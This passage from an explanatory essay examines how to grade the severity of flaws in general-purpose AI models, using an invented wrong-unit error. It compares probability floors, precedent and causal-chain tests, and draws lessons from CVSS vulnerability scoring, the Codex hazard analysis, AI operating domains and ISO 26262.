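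The Act's definition of a serious incident also covers harm that a system causes "directly or indirectly". In draft guidance from September 2025, the European Commission gave an example of indirect harm in which an AI system misreads a medical image, leading a doctor to make a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient. That example has one human decision between the error and the harm, and it doesn't settle whether a chain with four would count.

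### Four tests and three outcomes

The table applies the four tests to the invented wrong-unit flaw at 100 million errors a year. The first two outcomes come from the earlier example, and the third is absurd, so a sensible test should exclude it.

| Test | A patient dies in a clinic | A water supply poisons more than 100 people | A ruined dinner starts a chain of quarrels that ends in a war |
|---|---|---|---|
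| Probability floor (one expected case a year) | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count, if anyone can estimate it |
| Precedent | Counts, if human unit errors are precedents | Counts only if other kinds of dosing accident are precedents | Doesn't count, unless any quarrel that led to a war is a precedent |
| Traceable path | Counts | Counts | Counts, if the path may have enough steps |
| Comparison with other possibilities | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |

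### A probability floor

Part of the case for a floor comes from how people think about risk. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when strong emotions are involved, people focus on how bad an outcome is and give too little weight to its likelihood, especially when they are thinking about the worst case. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, report two experiments that show this. In one, the amount people would pay to remove a vividly described cancer risk from their drinking water stayed the same when the risk varied tenfold. In the other, people asked the same price to accept a painful but harmless electric shock whether its chance was 1% or 100%.

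Worst-credible-outcome grading seems likely to encourage probability neglect, because the grader has to picture the gravest result and then judge calmly whether it is likely enough to count. Sunstein thinks experts are less prone to this mistake than the public, so trained assessors may do better, but a written probability threshold would also help them.

American regulators have used such numbers. In a 1980 case about workplace benzene, the Supreme Court suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of cancer would be too small to justify regulation, while one in a thousand might well be significant. The workplace safety agency later treated 1.64 in 1,000 as significant and said that 0.6 in 100,000 might be approaching a safe level. The Environmental Protection Agency's acceptable risk ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, depending on the programme, so the floor can vary a hundredfold within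 one agency.

Whether an outcome clears the floor also depends on whether its probability is calculated per exposed person or per error. The regulators' figures are risks to one exposed person. In the invented example, a patient whose clinic receives a wrong unit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, which is at the top of the EPA's range. For a wrong-unit error picked at random from all uses, the chance of a death is 1 in 10 million, which is below the strictest EPA level. With 100 million such errors a year, ten deaths would be expected. A grader could therefore include or exclude the death by choosing the denominator.

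Sunstein argues that governments should attend to risks that are large in total even when they are small for each person. A 1 in 100,000 risk of death is a small problem if 100 people face it, but it means about 2,000 deaths if 200 million do. A developer whose model reaches hundreds of millions of people is in a similar position, which supports using the expected-occurrence formula rather than a minimum probability for each user.

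A harder problem is that nobody knows the probabilities, and asking experts for them doesn't always help. In *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (2016), the philosopher Gregor Betz describes the "guru fallacy" of treating expert estimates as probabilities without evidence that the experts know the particular subject. His examples come from surveys of climate scientists, including one in which the experts' degrees of belief were not consistent with one another. The same objection applies to treating the averages from Saeri and colleagues' panel of AI risk experts as measurements.

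But a floor doesn't always need a precise estimate. With 100 million wrong-unit errors a year, the expected number of mass poisonings is 0.001, and that estimate would have to be a thousand times too low before the poisoning entered the grade. The clinic death is much closer to the floor. If its estimate were ten times too high, the true figure would be right at the floor. A floor therefore works well for outcomes far above or below it, but badly for those nearby.

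When nobody can give even a rough range of probabilities, Sunstein himself accepts that it is reasonable to use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But maximin still needs a list of possible outcomes, so it doesn't tell a grader which ones belong on the list.

### Precedent

A grader could ask instead whether the outcome has ever happened. A second grader can look up the answer, so the reason for stopping is easy to check. Deciding what counts as a precedent is difficult. Clinicians confused units and gave fatal doses long before language models existed, so a death from a wrong unit has precedents if human errors count, but may have none if only errors by AI systems do.

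Some precedents are near misses. In 1983 an Air Canada airliner ran out of fuel in mid-air after ground staff and crew mixed up pounds and kilograms. The pilots glided it to a disused airfield and nobody died. To use this case as a precedent, a grader would first have to decide how bad it could credibly have been, which is the same question the grader was trying to answer by using a precedent.

The test can also count too many outcomes as credible. Assessors of medical devices have found that one fatal infection from a small cut is enough to get every rough edge on a device graded as potentially fatal. The problem is worse for a general-purpose model because its errors can resemble accidents from any field. If a model sometimes gets arithmetic wrong, its grade would reflect the worst disaster that an arithmetic error has ever caused.

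The best-known weakness of a precedent test is that it misses any kind of event that has not happened before. In University of Chicago Press' *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, the sociologist Lee Clarke makes this point by citing the political scientist Scott Sagan's remark that "things that have never happened before happen all the time". His examples are Chernobyl and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

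Betz uses the term "verificationist fallacy" for the related mistake of treating an outcome as impossible because nobody has yet shown it to be possible. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change based the range for future sea-level rise in its 2001 report only on climate model simulations. Those models, as people knew at the time, left out the melting of the polar ice sheets, so the range was too narrow. A grader who considers only recorded AI accidents would make the same mistake if new uses bring new ways to fail.

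### Thinking in possibilities

In *Worst Cases* (2005), Clarke makes a broader argument for thinking more about consequences and relying less on the odds. His reason, as quoted on the blog idiolect, is that risks look safe in terms of probabilities "because almost any future big event is unlikely". His preferred example is flying. Passengers know that a crash is extremely improbable, and they also know what would follow from a serious failure at thirty thousand feet. He thinks it reasonable to worry about both.

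In the abstract of his 2008 essay *Possibilistic thinking*, Clarke says he wants possibilities to balance probabilities, not that likelihood should be ignored. Sunstein worries mainly about a frightened public that demands protection from sharks, while Clarke worries mainly about officials who used small odds as an excuse for not preparing. A team deciding which AI flaws to fix could likewise overreact to a frightening outcome or dismiss an unlikely one.

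Counting possibilities without any filter would, however, saturate the scale at once. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, offers a filter that needs no probabilities. He is a philosopher writing about nanotechnology, where critics warned of self-replicating machines and enthusiasts promised the end of major diseases, although nobody knew whether either was feasible. Both sides relied on what he calls a mere possibility argument:

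1. *A* can lead to *B*.
2. *B* would be bad.
3. So *A* should not happen.

The positive version replaces "bad" with "good" and recommends *A*. Hansson objects that anyone can construct an unlimited number of these arguments. Almost any action, or doing nothing, could set off social conflicts that end in a war, so that possibility gives no reason to prefer one action over another. Hansson calls this unspecific uncertainty and says that people can usually leave it out of their decisions.

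Hansson proposes two ways to find out whether a possibility is specific. Under the test of alternative effects, the bare possibility that *A* leads to *B* doesn't count against *A* if *A* could just as plausibly lead to something at least as good as *B* is bad. Under the test of alternative causes, it doesn't count if something at least as bad is just as plausible without *A*, because avoiding *A* would then gain nothing. Hansson thinks the fear that nanotechnology will widen the gap between rich and poor fails this second test, because any useful new technology could do the same.

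Hansson wrote these tests for choices between options, so to apply them to the wrong-unit flaw, let *A* be leaving it in the model and not-*A* be fixing it. The war fails the test of alternative causes, because a correct recipe can also end in a bad dinner and a quarrel. The clinic death passes, because fixing the flaw would remove that route to an overdose, and a wrong unit is much less likely to save a patient by accident than to harm one. The model might also save lives by spotting a doctor's mistake, but that is a reason to keep the model, not to leave the flaw in it.

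The mass poisoning also passes, because a thousandfold error in a chemical dose is a specific danger in a waterworks. Hansson's tests separate the war from the poisoning without any numbers, but they can't separate the poisoning from the single death. In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, Betz (2016) calls symmetry arguments of this kind "weak and preliminary", since they consider only some of the possible effects and more elaborate reasoning will replace them. Hansson describes the two tests as only a beginning.

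Hansson takes some bare possibilities seriously. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when somebody warns him that it could be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think that it is, but he should still put it down. Part of the reason must be that he gives up nothing by doing so. A possibility that justifies an easy precaution may therefore be too weak to justify a burdensome one. If a top grade only triggers an automatic check of units, a low threshold does little harm, but if it takes a product off the market, the threshold should be higher. If the same severity grade is used for both decisions, its threshold can't be right for each.

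### Tracing the path

Clarke's book described the flooding of New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina caused it in 2005. He told an interviewer that the disaster was "predictable and predicted", since engineers had ways to keep the water out and researchers had estimated roughly how many residents would not leave. Planners could take the outcome seriously without a precise probability because they could describe how it would happen.

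The third test generalises this. An outcome counts if somebody can write down a chain of steps from the error to the harm, each consistent with what people know. For the clinic death, the model writes grams instead of milligrams, a nurse copies the figure, the pump accepts it and the patient receives a fatal dose. Another grader can check each step, for instance by asking whether the pump has an upper limit.

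The difficulty is whether to count a step that nobody has confirmed or ruled out. A grader who accepts only confirmed steps will miss real dangers, but accepting every step that hasn't been disproved will exclude almost nothing. Betz (2009), in *Varieties of Possibility*, calls these positions modal inductivism and modal falsificationism and treats the choice between them as a dilemma.

Until 1986, Sunstein reports, US federal rules required agencies to include a worst-case analysis in their environmental impact statements and to indicate how probable the worst case was. The Reagan administration replaced this with a duty to consider improbable effects only if they were supported by real evidence rather than conjecture. The Supreme Court upheld the change in 1989, in a case where the Forest Service had declined to explore the worst outcome, the devastation of a herd of mule deer in Washington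 State. Sunstein points out that under the newer approach, an agency opening an estuary to supertankers might not have to investigate a catastrophic oil spill.

Even a thorough search for paths to grave harm can miss one. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, physicists examined whether it could create stable black holes that would swallow the Earth, and found no consistent account of how it could. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe, but he calls it fallacious to infer safety from this, because the physicists could refute only the accounts that somebody had thought of. A developer who finds no path from a flaw to a grave harm is in the same position, and has far less established theory to draw on.

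To avoid this dilemma, Betz (2010), in *What's the worst case?*, recommends reporting separately what people have shown to be possible, what they have shown to be impossible, and what they have merely suggested. A developer could then report two worst cases for the wrong-unit flaw: a patient's death, the worst confirmed outcome, and a mass poisoning, the worst that nobody has ruled out. That would be more honest than giving a single grade, but somebody would still have to decide which of the two should set the flaw's priority. Betz acknowledges that his scheme raises doubts about whether the standard decision rules still apply.

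### Limiting the length of the chain

With enough steps, a traceable path can connect almost any error to almost any harm. The obvious remedy is to limit the number of steps, since a chain becomes less probable as it gets longer. If each step has probability *p*, given that the earlier ones have happened, a chain of *n* steps has probability *pⁿ*. With a one-in-ten chance at each step, a six-step chain has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Such chains still persuade people because each step sounds quite possible.

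A step limit is therefore a rough substitute for a probability floor, and it needs no estimates. It is accurate only when steps are about equally likely. If each step has a 50% chance, a chain of nineteen still has a probability above one in a million. A chain of two steps can be very improbable if one of them is a coincidence. The number of steps also depends on how people divide the chain. "The nurse gives the dose" is one step, or five if the account includes reading the order, finding the vial, drawing up the liquid, checking the label and injecting it.

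Counting independent human decisions is harder to manipulate. One possible rule would count an outcome only if no more than one person, judging independently of the model, had to miss the error. This resembles EUROCONTROL's rule of thumb that assessors generally need not assume several unrelated failures at once. The death would count in a clinic where a nurse is the only check, but not in one that also has a pharmacist. The mass poisoning would not count if an operator, a supervisor and a laboratory all had to miss the wrong dose. The war would not count either, because it requires bad decisions from a great many people. The rule gives largely the same results as the probability floor at 100 million errors a year, without requiring any estimates.

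The grade would also stop rising with use, because the number of people in the chain stays the same however many errors the model makes. That removes the cause of the problem in the original argument. But in the invented clinics, even with a pharmacist who catches 99 of every 100 wrong doses, 10 billion errors a year would still lead to ten expected deaths, and the rule would count none of them.

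The word "independently" also matters, because a pharmacist who checks a dose by asking the same model, or another product built on it, may receive the same wrong unit. Two people have then looked at the dose, but at most one has checked it independently, and perhaps neither has. This becomes more likely as more products use the same model. If an AI agent sets the pump itself, with no human decision in between, every harm the pump can do would count.

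Deliberate harm needs separate treatment. A poisoner who uses a model's answer makes several decisions before committing the crime, and a rule that treated each one as a barrier would exclude the misuse that the AI Act's drafters wanted providers to foresee. Only people who would stop the harm if they noticed it should count as barriers. To identify them, a grader has to know which clinic or waterworks is using the model.

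## What happened when software flaws were graded by worst case?

Software security teams have graded flaws for two decades without knowing who would use the software. Most use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, a non-profit association of security teams. CVSS turns a short description of a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as High and scores of 9.0 or higher as Critical, and many organisations use these labels to decide what to repair first.

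Grading software flaws most resembles grading a general-purpose model when the flaw is in a library, a package of code that other developers build into their products. The maker of an image-conversion library can't know whether it will be used in a photo album on a laptop or in a hospital's records system.

### How CVSS grades a library

Every CVSS score starts with the Base metrics, which describe the flaw itself. Some cover how hard an attack would be, based on factors such as whether the attacker can reach the software over a network, needs an account, or has to get a user to open a file. The others cover how much the attacker could read data (confidentiality), alter it (integrity) or make the system unavailable (availability). Analysts rate each of these three effects High, Low or None.

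The Base score is a context-free grade that reflects "the reasonable worst-case impact across different deployed environments", according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, published in January 2026, explains that "reasonable" means a plausible, high-impact scenario that fits how people typically deploy and attack such software, not the worst case in all imaginable scenarios. Air traffic assessors make much the same distinction between worst credible and worst conceivable outcomes.

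FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* also gives analysts a rule for ending the chain of consequences, which is to count only a final outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve. Suppose a flaw in a web server lets a stranger read the administrator's password. The analyst counts only a loss of confidentiality, because nobody has shown that the stranger has anywhere to enter the password. If the attacker already has an ordinary account on the machine, they could log out and log back in as the administrator, so integrity and availability count as well. A second analyst can check this reasoning, so the rule passes the stopping test.

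Analysts often can't tell how other developers will use a library, so an extra rule requires them to work out the reasonable worst case and, where possible, write down the assumptions behind it. Some programs would reasonably accept pictures from strangers over the internet and pass them unchecked to the image-conversion library, so the analyst assumes an attack over a network. If the library might run with either ordinary or high privileges, the analyst assumes high ones.

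Each product that contains the library should then get its own score. If the product only opens files on the user's computer, the attack counts as local. If the product never calls the faulty function, its score is 0.

The same flaw can also deserve different Base scores on different versions or platforms of a product. FIRST allows several scores, but anyone who provides only one must use the highest. This is the same maximum rule as in the argument about general-purpose models, but it covers versions and platforms instead of deployment contexts.

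### One library flaw, from 9.3 to 0

Organisations that use the software can adjust the Base score with two optional groups of metrics. Environmental metrics describe the organisation's own systems and safeguards, and the Threat metric describes whether anyone has a working exploit, meaning a way to attack the flaw.

Suppose the image-conversion library has a flaw that lets a stranger take complete control of the system running it, over the network, without an account or any action by a user. FIRST's consumer guide gives the official version 4.0 scores for a flaw with this profile. In the table, each safeguard is added to the ones above it, except in the last row.

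| What the organisation knows about its own product | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the Base metrics | 9.3 | Critical |
| A firewall keeps the product off the internet | 8.7 | High |
| An intrusion-prevention system recognises the attack | 7.7 | High |
| The attacker would need administrator rights, and a user would have to take a deliberate step | 5.4 | Medium |
| Other safeguards limit what the attacker could read, change or disrupt | 1.0 | Low |
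| Nobody knows of a working exploit | 0.1 | Low |
| The product never calls the faulty function | 0 | None |

A single safeguard lowers the score only slightly. Even if an attacker could reach the system only from its own console, the score would fall from 9.3 to 8.6. It takes several safeguards together to bring it down to Medium.

The table also shows that the Base score gives the owner of one product little information. A score of 9.3 is a fair upper limit for the library, but a product that never uses the faulty part should score 0. An organisation that looked only at the Base score would give the same urgency to repairing products that use the faulty part and products that don't.

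### Why the scores bunch near the top

Part of the bunching comes from the formula. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out the calculation for version 3.1, which they describe as the most widely accepted one. For a flaw whose effects stay inside one security boundary, the score is the sum of an impact part and an exploitability part, rounded and capped at 10. The impact part is

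6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

where *C*, *I* and *A* are the weights for losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The weight is 0.56 for a High loss and 0 for none. The exploitability part is at most about 3.9, for an attack over the network that needs no special conditions, no account and no action by a user.

If such an attack gives the attacker full control, the impact part is 5.87 and the score is 9.8. If the attacker can only crash the program, the impact part is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.6, and the score is 7.5. An easy attack therefore reaches the High band if any one of the three losses is High.

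*An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools* (2026) reports an average version 3 score of 7.11 for 215,085 flaws, which falls in the High band. The paper focuses on a narrower group of 464 flaws that let an attacker make a program hang by sending it text to search. These attacks are easy to carry out but do limited damage, and the flaws' average score is 6.88, only 0.23 points below the average for the larger group.

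*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2011 analysis of version 2 scores that found most flaws were rated Medium, which also made it hard to decide what to repair first. Changing the formula moved the cluster to a different rating, but many flaws still share a label.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) examined 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. More than half had CVSS scores of 7 or higher. A list of the 20 highest-scoring flaws included 198 because so many tied with the one in twentieth place. A team with time to repair only 20 would have needed another way to choose among them.

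### How many high-scored flaws attackers use

The Base score also assumes that a working exploit exists. According to FIRST's consumer guide, only 3% to 5% of published flaws have known exploits, so analysts are usually grading an attack that nobody is known to be able to carry out.

Koscinski and colleagues checked their 600 flaws against a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used, kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Thirteen were in it, and 12 of those had CVSS scores above 7. Since more than 300 flaws scored that high, at most about 4% of the high-scored flaws had a recorded attack. The true share may be larger because the catalogue misses some attacks, and it could grow if attackers use more of these flaws later.

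These figures partly support CVSS. If its scores were unrelated to attacks, about seven or eight of the 13 attacked flaws would have scored above 7 by chance, assuming that slightly more than half of all the flaws scored that high. The scores missed very few of the attacked flaws, but they also directed teams to hundreds of flaws that no attacker is known to have exploited. Thirteen cases from one company are too few to show how much better than chance the scores are.

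Hellsten and colleagues cite a larger study by Tan and others that compared about 132,000 CVSS severity scores with 270,000 forecasts of exploitation and found no clear correlation. However, errors in the forecasts could have hidden a real connection between severity and exploitation.

### Scorers who have different products in mind

If a worst case limits a grade, two people grading the same flaw should give it the same grade. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared scores from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue, with scores from the companies, researchers and other bodies that register new flaws. The two sides gave different scores to 26,931 (61%) of the roughly 44,000 flaws they had both scored.

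Disagreement among all flaws is probably lower, because the NVD sometimes publishes no score of its own when it has no objection to the registering body's. When Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the analysis and counted every such case as agreement, the share of registering bodies that differed from the NVD on at least one metric for their median flaw fell from 73% to 48%.

Some of the disagreement arose because scorers had different environments in mind, and each was right about their own. For example, certain versions of the Linux operating system turn on a security feature called SELinux by default, which makes some flaws harder to exploit. People who score flaws for those versions may give lower scores than people who score the original code. The Base score is supposed to be independent of context, but scorers still picture some environment when they fill it in.

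Missing information pushes scores up. NVD analysts told Zhang and colleagues that they may have to assume the worst case when a report leaves out key details. According to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, if a vendor announces a flaw but gives no details, the NVD gives it the maximum score of 10.0. This is cautious, but it gives a flaw whose severity is unknown the same score as one known to be devastating.

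Organisations are also inconsistent in their own ratings. Zhang and colleagues grouped flaws that Microsoft had described in identical words, and found differing ratings in 207 of the 291 groups. Many of these flaws were of different types or in different products, but 75 of 159 groups still had differing ratings when the researchers compared only flaws of the same type in the same product. Some of those flaws may differ in ways that Microsoft's standard descriptions leave out.

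Wunder and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score common kinds of flaw. Nine months later, they gave 59 of the users the same flaws again, and 68% of those 59 gave different severity ratings. The users usually spent about five minutes on an assessment, and 30% had never read the official documents. Although 85% of the 196 thought CVSS inconsistent, 80% found it useful.

Zhang and colleagues report that agreement has improved since 2025. FIRST's stopping rule is fairly clear as written, but analysts still have to judge what an attacker could reasonably achieve, and their judgments vary more than one would expect from a score given to one decimal place.

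### The adjustments few people make

FIRST, which maintains CVSS, says that the Base score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. The designers intended the organisation that runs the software to complete the assessment, because only its staff know where the software is and what it does.

Few organisations seem to adjust scores for their own environment, though the evidence for this is the judgment of people who work with the system rather than counts. FIRST's consumer guide calls scores with only Environmental metrics added "rare". Rapid7's *Exposure Management* (2023), a blog post from a security company, says that only one group of metrics had been used in practice until then. The NVD publishes Base scores and leaves environmental ones to users.

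The work is considerable because an organisation needs an up-to-date list of its machines, what each one does and which safeguards protect it. In README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here's what's changed*, Mayuresh Dani of the security company Qualys says that organisations will fall back on the supplier's scores and "these fields will not be used" unless they have the staff to add this information. A company that doesn't know whether a flaw affects a critical machine has to assume the worst, so skipping the work leaves the score high.

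FIRST illustrates the adjustment with a screen that shows a cafeteria's menu. The data is public, a wrong menu does little harm, and if the screen fails people can ask the staff what is for lunch. A flaw in its software could have a Critical Base score and still deserve very little attention, but the adjustment depends on somebody recording that the machine only shows menus.

### Four repairs

The simplest repair, introduced with CVSS version 4.0, is a label showing which metrics went into a score. CVSS-B means Base metrics only, CVSS-BT adds Threat, CVSS-BE adds Environmental, and CVSS-BTE includes all three. The label keeps readers from mistaking a supplier's worst case for a local assessment. It doesn't change the number, so a team that sorts a list by CVSS-B will still find many flaws near the top of the scale.

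The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw in the next 30 days. Its statistical model learns from past attacks, published exploit code and descriptions of flaws, and updates the estimates daily. EPSS avoids the crowding problem almost to excess, with only four of the 600 Microsoft flaws in its top three occupied bands.

Koscinski and colleagues also checked how much warning EPSS had given for the 1,226 flaws in CISA's catalogue. Before CISA listed them, only 19.9% had ever received a probability of 50% or more, and 22.4% had no score. This is weak advance warning, but it doesn't prove the probabilities wrong. If attackers use five of every hundred flaws that EPSS puts at 5%, the forecast is accurate, even though all five had low scores. The data ends in December 2024, before FIRST released the current version of EPSS.

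A low probability also depends on the period it covers. Hellsten and colleagues convert the 30-day figure, *P*, to a year by assuming that it stays constant:

1 − (1 − *P*)^(365/30)

A 1% chance of exploitation in 30 days becomes about 11.5% in a year. The longer period was needed for a study of a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers hit in 2015. EPSS gives very low scores to flaws in power substations, since criminals can't easily make money from them. A team that sorted by EPSS alone would put those flaws near the bottom, even though attackers with other motives may want to cut off the electricity.

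Carnegie Mellon University's Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. In CISA's version, the user answers four questions: whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and how much it would affect the organisation's mission and the public's well-being. The answers lead to one of four instructions, from "Track" (repair the flaw on the normal schedule) to "Act" (repair it as soon as possible).

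The question about mission and well-being makes SSVC a context-anchored grade, and the answer strongly affects the grades. When Koscinski and colleagues answered "high" for all 600 flaws, the 13 that attackers had used all got "Act", but more than half of the 600 were in the top categories. With "medium", only eight flaws got "Act", all among the 13. With "low", none of the 13 did. The good result for "medium" is partly circular, because the team had used CISA's catalogue to answer the question about current attacks.

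Microsoft publishes two ratings for software flaws. Its severity rating, from Low to Critical, reflects the worst theoretical outcome of exploiting a flaw, and its Exploitability Index estimates how likely exploitation is. The index can therefore rank one Critical flaw ahead of another. This resembles aviation's Event Risk Classification, which pairs the most credible accident with the strength of the remaining barriers. Koscinski and colleagues tested an academic tool also called the Exploitability Index, so their results don't show how well Microsoft's works.

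Researchers disagree about whether to merge such measures. Hellsten and colleagues favour a composite score, while Koscinski and colleagues warn that averaging could amplify the noise. Koscinski's team compared four systems and found only five flaws in the top 100 of all four, which the team attributes to the systems measuring different things. A severe flaw that nobody attacks and a mild one that is widely attacked may get the same average, although they call for different responses.

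### Where the comparison with AI models fails

CVSS limits which consequences count because it measures what happens to computers. Under FIRST's user guide, when a flaw crashes a web server, the effect on people who rely on the server is secondary and doesn't count as damage to another system. A crash at a hospital can therefore have the same Base score as a crash at a florist. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, users can now assess human safety themselves, and suppliers can add a safety note that doesn't change the score.

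Most of the harm from a model's error occurs beyond that stopping point. In the invented wrong-unit example, the model runs normally, and nobody steals data, breaks into a system or takes it offline. An analyst who counted only technical losses might well score the flaw 0, because the CVSS formula returns 0 when there is no impact. To score it any higher, the analyst would have to trace the output's effects on the nurse and the patient, and FIRST's rule doesn't set a later stopping point.

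Another difference is that most software flaws do no harm until somebody exploits them, which is why a catalogue of past attacks is useful evidence. The wrong-unit error can do harm without an attacker, whenever the model makes it and somebody relies on the answer. The comparison with software flaws works better for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules, and some people who grade jailbreaks have modelled their scales on CVSS.

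Software and AI models also differ in how they can be repaired. A software supplier can often publish a patch, and a customer can check whether a product contains the faulty version or calls the faulty function. A model's developer can retrain it to confuse units less often, but may not be able to show that it will never do so again. The model also has no separate unit-handling function that a product can avoid calling. A product's developer could still add an ordinary program that checks every quantity before anyone sees it, which would lower the grade as a firewall does, but only for that product.

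## Can the grade be tied to a particular deployment?

CVSS scores a flaw first and leaves its context for later, and few organisations take the second step. Some safety engineers want the opposite order for AI. They would grade a flaw only after somebody had described a deployment, and the grade would hold only for that deployment. The premise that adding contexts can only raise a grade would then fail, because an error in an intensive care unit would not affect the flaw's grade in a recipe assistant.

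The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf has set out the most detailed version of this proposal for AI, after working on an earlier attempt to assess a real model.

### The hazard analysis of Codex

Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, assessed Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on public code to write programs from plain-English descriptions. Their reference point was a version that users would reach through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model.

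Hazard analysts normally begin with what a system does and how it fails. Nobody knew this about Codex, so its hazard analysis began with tests of its abilities. Codex handled two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It did best when the problem fit in a single function.

The team then rated each hazard for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and for probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The two ratings form a code that determines who has to act.

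| Code | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A | Unacceptable: stop and fix the problem at once |
| 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C | Undesirable: upper management accepts or rejects the risk |
| 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B | Acceptable after management review |
| 4C, 4D, 4E | Acceptable without review |

The most severe hazard in the published sample was that hostile groups could use Codex to build weapons or aerospace systems. It got 1E because Codex could write only short, tightly specified pieces of code. A more ordinary hazard, that Codex adds further bugs while completing a programmer's buggy code, got 2B, a more urgent grade.

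Codex's lack of skill kept the weapons hazard low, and Khlaaf and colleagues warned that the risk might grow as the model advanced. This kind of limit lasts only until the next model, but one that comes from the deployment can survive an upgrade.

Graders of general-purpose models should avoid copying the severity scale's broad definition of direct harm. Category 1 lists "direct harm" next to death, and the team defined direct harm to include information that "causes or contributes to risk of" emotional injury or damage to property. Under a literal reading, the 500-gram saffron recipe is a catastrophe because it contributes to the risk of wasting expensive saffron. Khlaaf and colleagues clearly didn't intend this, because category 4 covers errors that do no lasting harm. But an outside grader who applied the definitions literally could put almost anything in the top category.

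### An operating domain for AI

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that the hazard sources in the Codex analysis, such as "application" and "system design", were too general to lead assessors to specific hazards. It was also unclear how anyone could repeat the analysis across the many uses of a general-purpose model.

Khlaaf's remedy borrows from self-driving cars the idea of an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which an automated system is supposed to work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow, so its makers state which conditions they designed it for. General-purpose models have no such description, and Khlaaf argues that this has made their risk "intractable" to evaluate. She compares them with aircraft, where regulators certify a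 particular design against particular requirements rather than a generic vehicle for every purpose. For a model used in many fields, she wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

An assessor following her method first chooses one of 17 application domains, such as human health, law or finance, and a level of the system to examine, such as its design or its day-to-day operation. The assessor then works through four more lists, which cover the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, legally protected characteristics such as age and race, and the organisation's assets. Each hazard gets its own row with a severity, a probability and a proposed remedy. The assessor grades the hazard again after each remedy until no undesirable risk remains.

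One of her sample rows concerns a skin cancer classifier whose training data under-represents people with darker skin, so it is more likely to misclassify their cancers as benign. She grades this 2B. The row specifies the field, users, affected group and faulty part, so a second assessor could dispute the grade on the same terms.

Naming a domain still leaves 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384 ways to combine one top-level entry from each of the other four lists. Most will be irrelevant, but Khlaaf wants assessors to consider every category even where they see no risk.

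She also leaves estimating likelihood out of her method, since nobody can yet calculate how often a trained model will fail. The operating domain therefore helps with severity, because it narrows the outcomes a grader has to consider, but helps less with likelihood. It also depends on someone having thought of the relevant conditions, and Ryan and McDermid (2024) point out in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that describing the domain relies on people's understanding of how conditions vary and what limits to expect.

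### How carmakers rate a fault

Carmakers already grade by situation under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Its definitions, quoted in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), distinguish a hazard, a potential source of harm caused by a malfunction, from a hazardous event, which combines a hazard with an operational situation. Engineers rate hazardous events, not faults by themselves, because the danger of losing the headlights, for example, depends on whether it is night.

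*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes the procedure. Engineers list the ways in which a system could malfunction and the driving situations in which each malfunction would be dangerous. They then rate each combination on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (the situation almost never arises) to E4 (it arises very frequently).
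- Controllability reflects how well an average driver could avoid the harm, and C3 is the worst class.

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an integrity level from A to D, which determines how rigorously the company has to engineer the system. Adding up the three class numbers is a shortcut that gives the same results. A total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Events with a lower total, or a zero on any of the scales, need only ordinary quality management.

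Suppose a car's headlights fail. On an unlit country road at night, an engineer might choose S3, E3 and C2, which add up to 8 and give level B. On a lit city street, S2, E4 and C1 add up to 7 and give level A. At noon nobody gets hurt, so the fault has no level. The engineer then designs the headlights to level B, the highest of these.

This is the maximum rule again, but it causes much less trouble for carmakers than for graders of general-purpose models. The list of driving situations is long but familiar, and a rare situation lowers the total. Most important, exposure refers to the use of one vehicle. Under the standard, engineers ignore how many vehicles will carry the system, so a fault gets the same level whether a company sells ten thousand cars or ten million. Growth in use, which caused the rise in the invented wrong-unit example, therefore has no effect here. The drawback is that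 the level doesn't reflect total deaths, which will be a thousand times higher for the larger company if everything else is equal.

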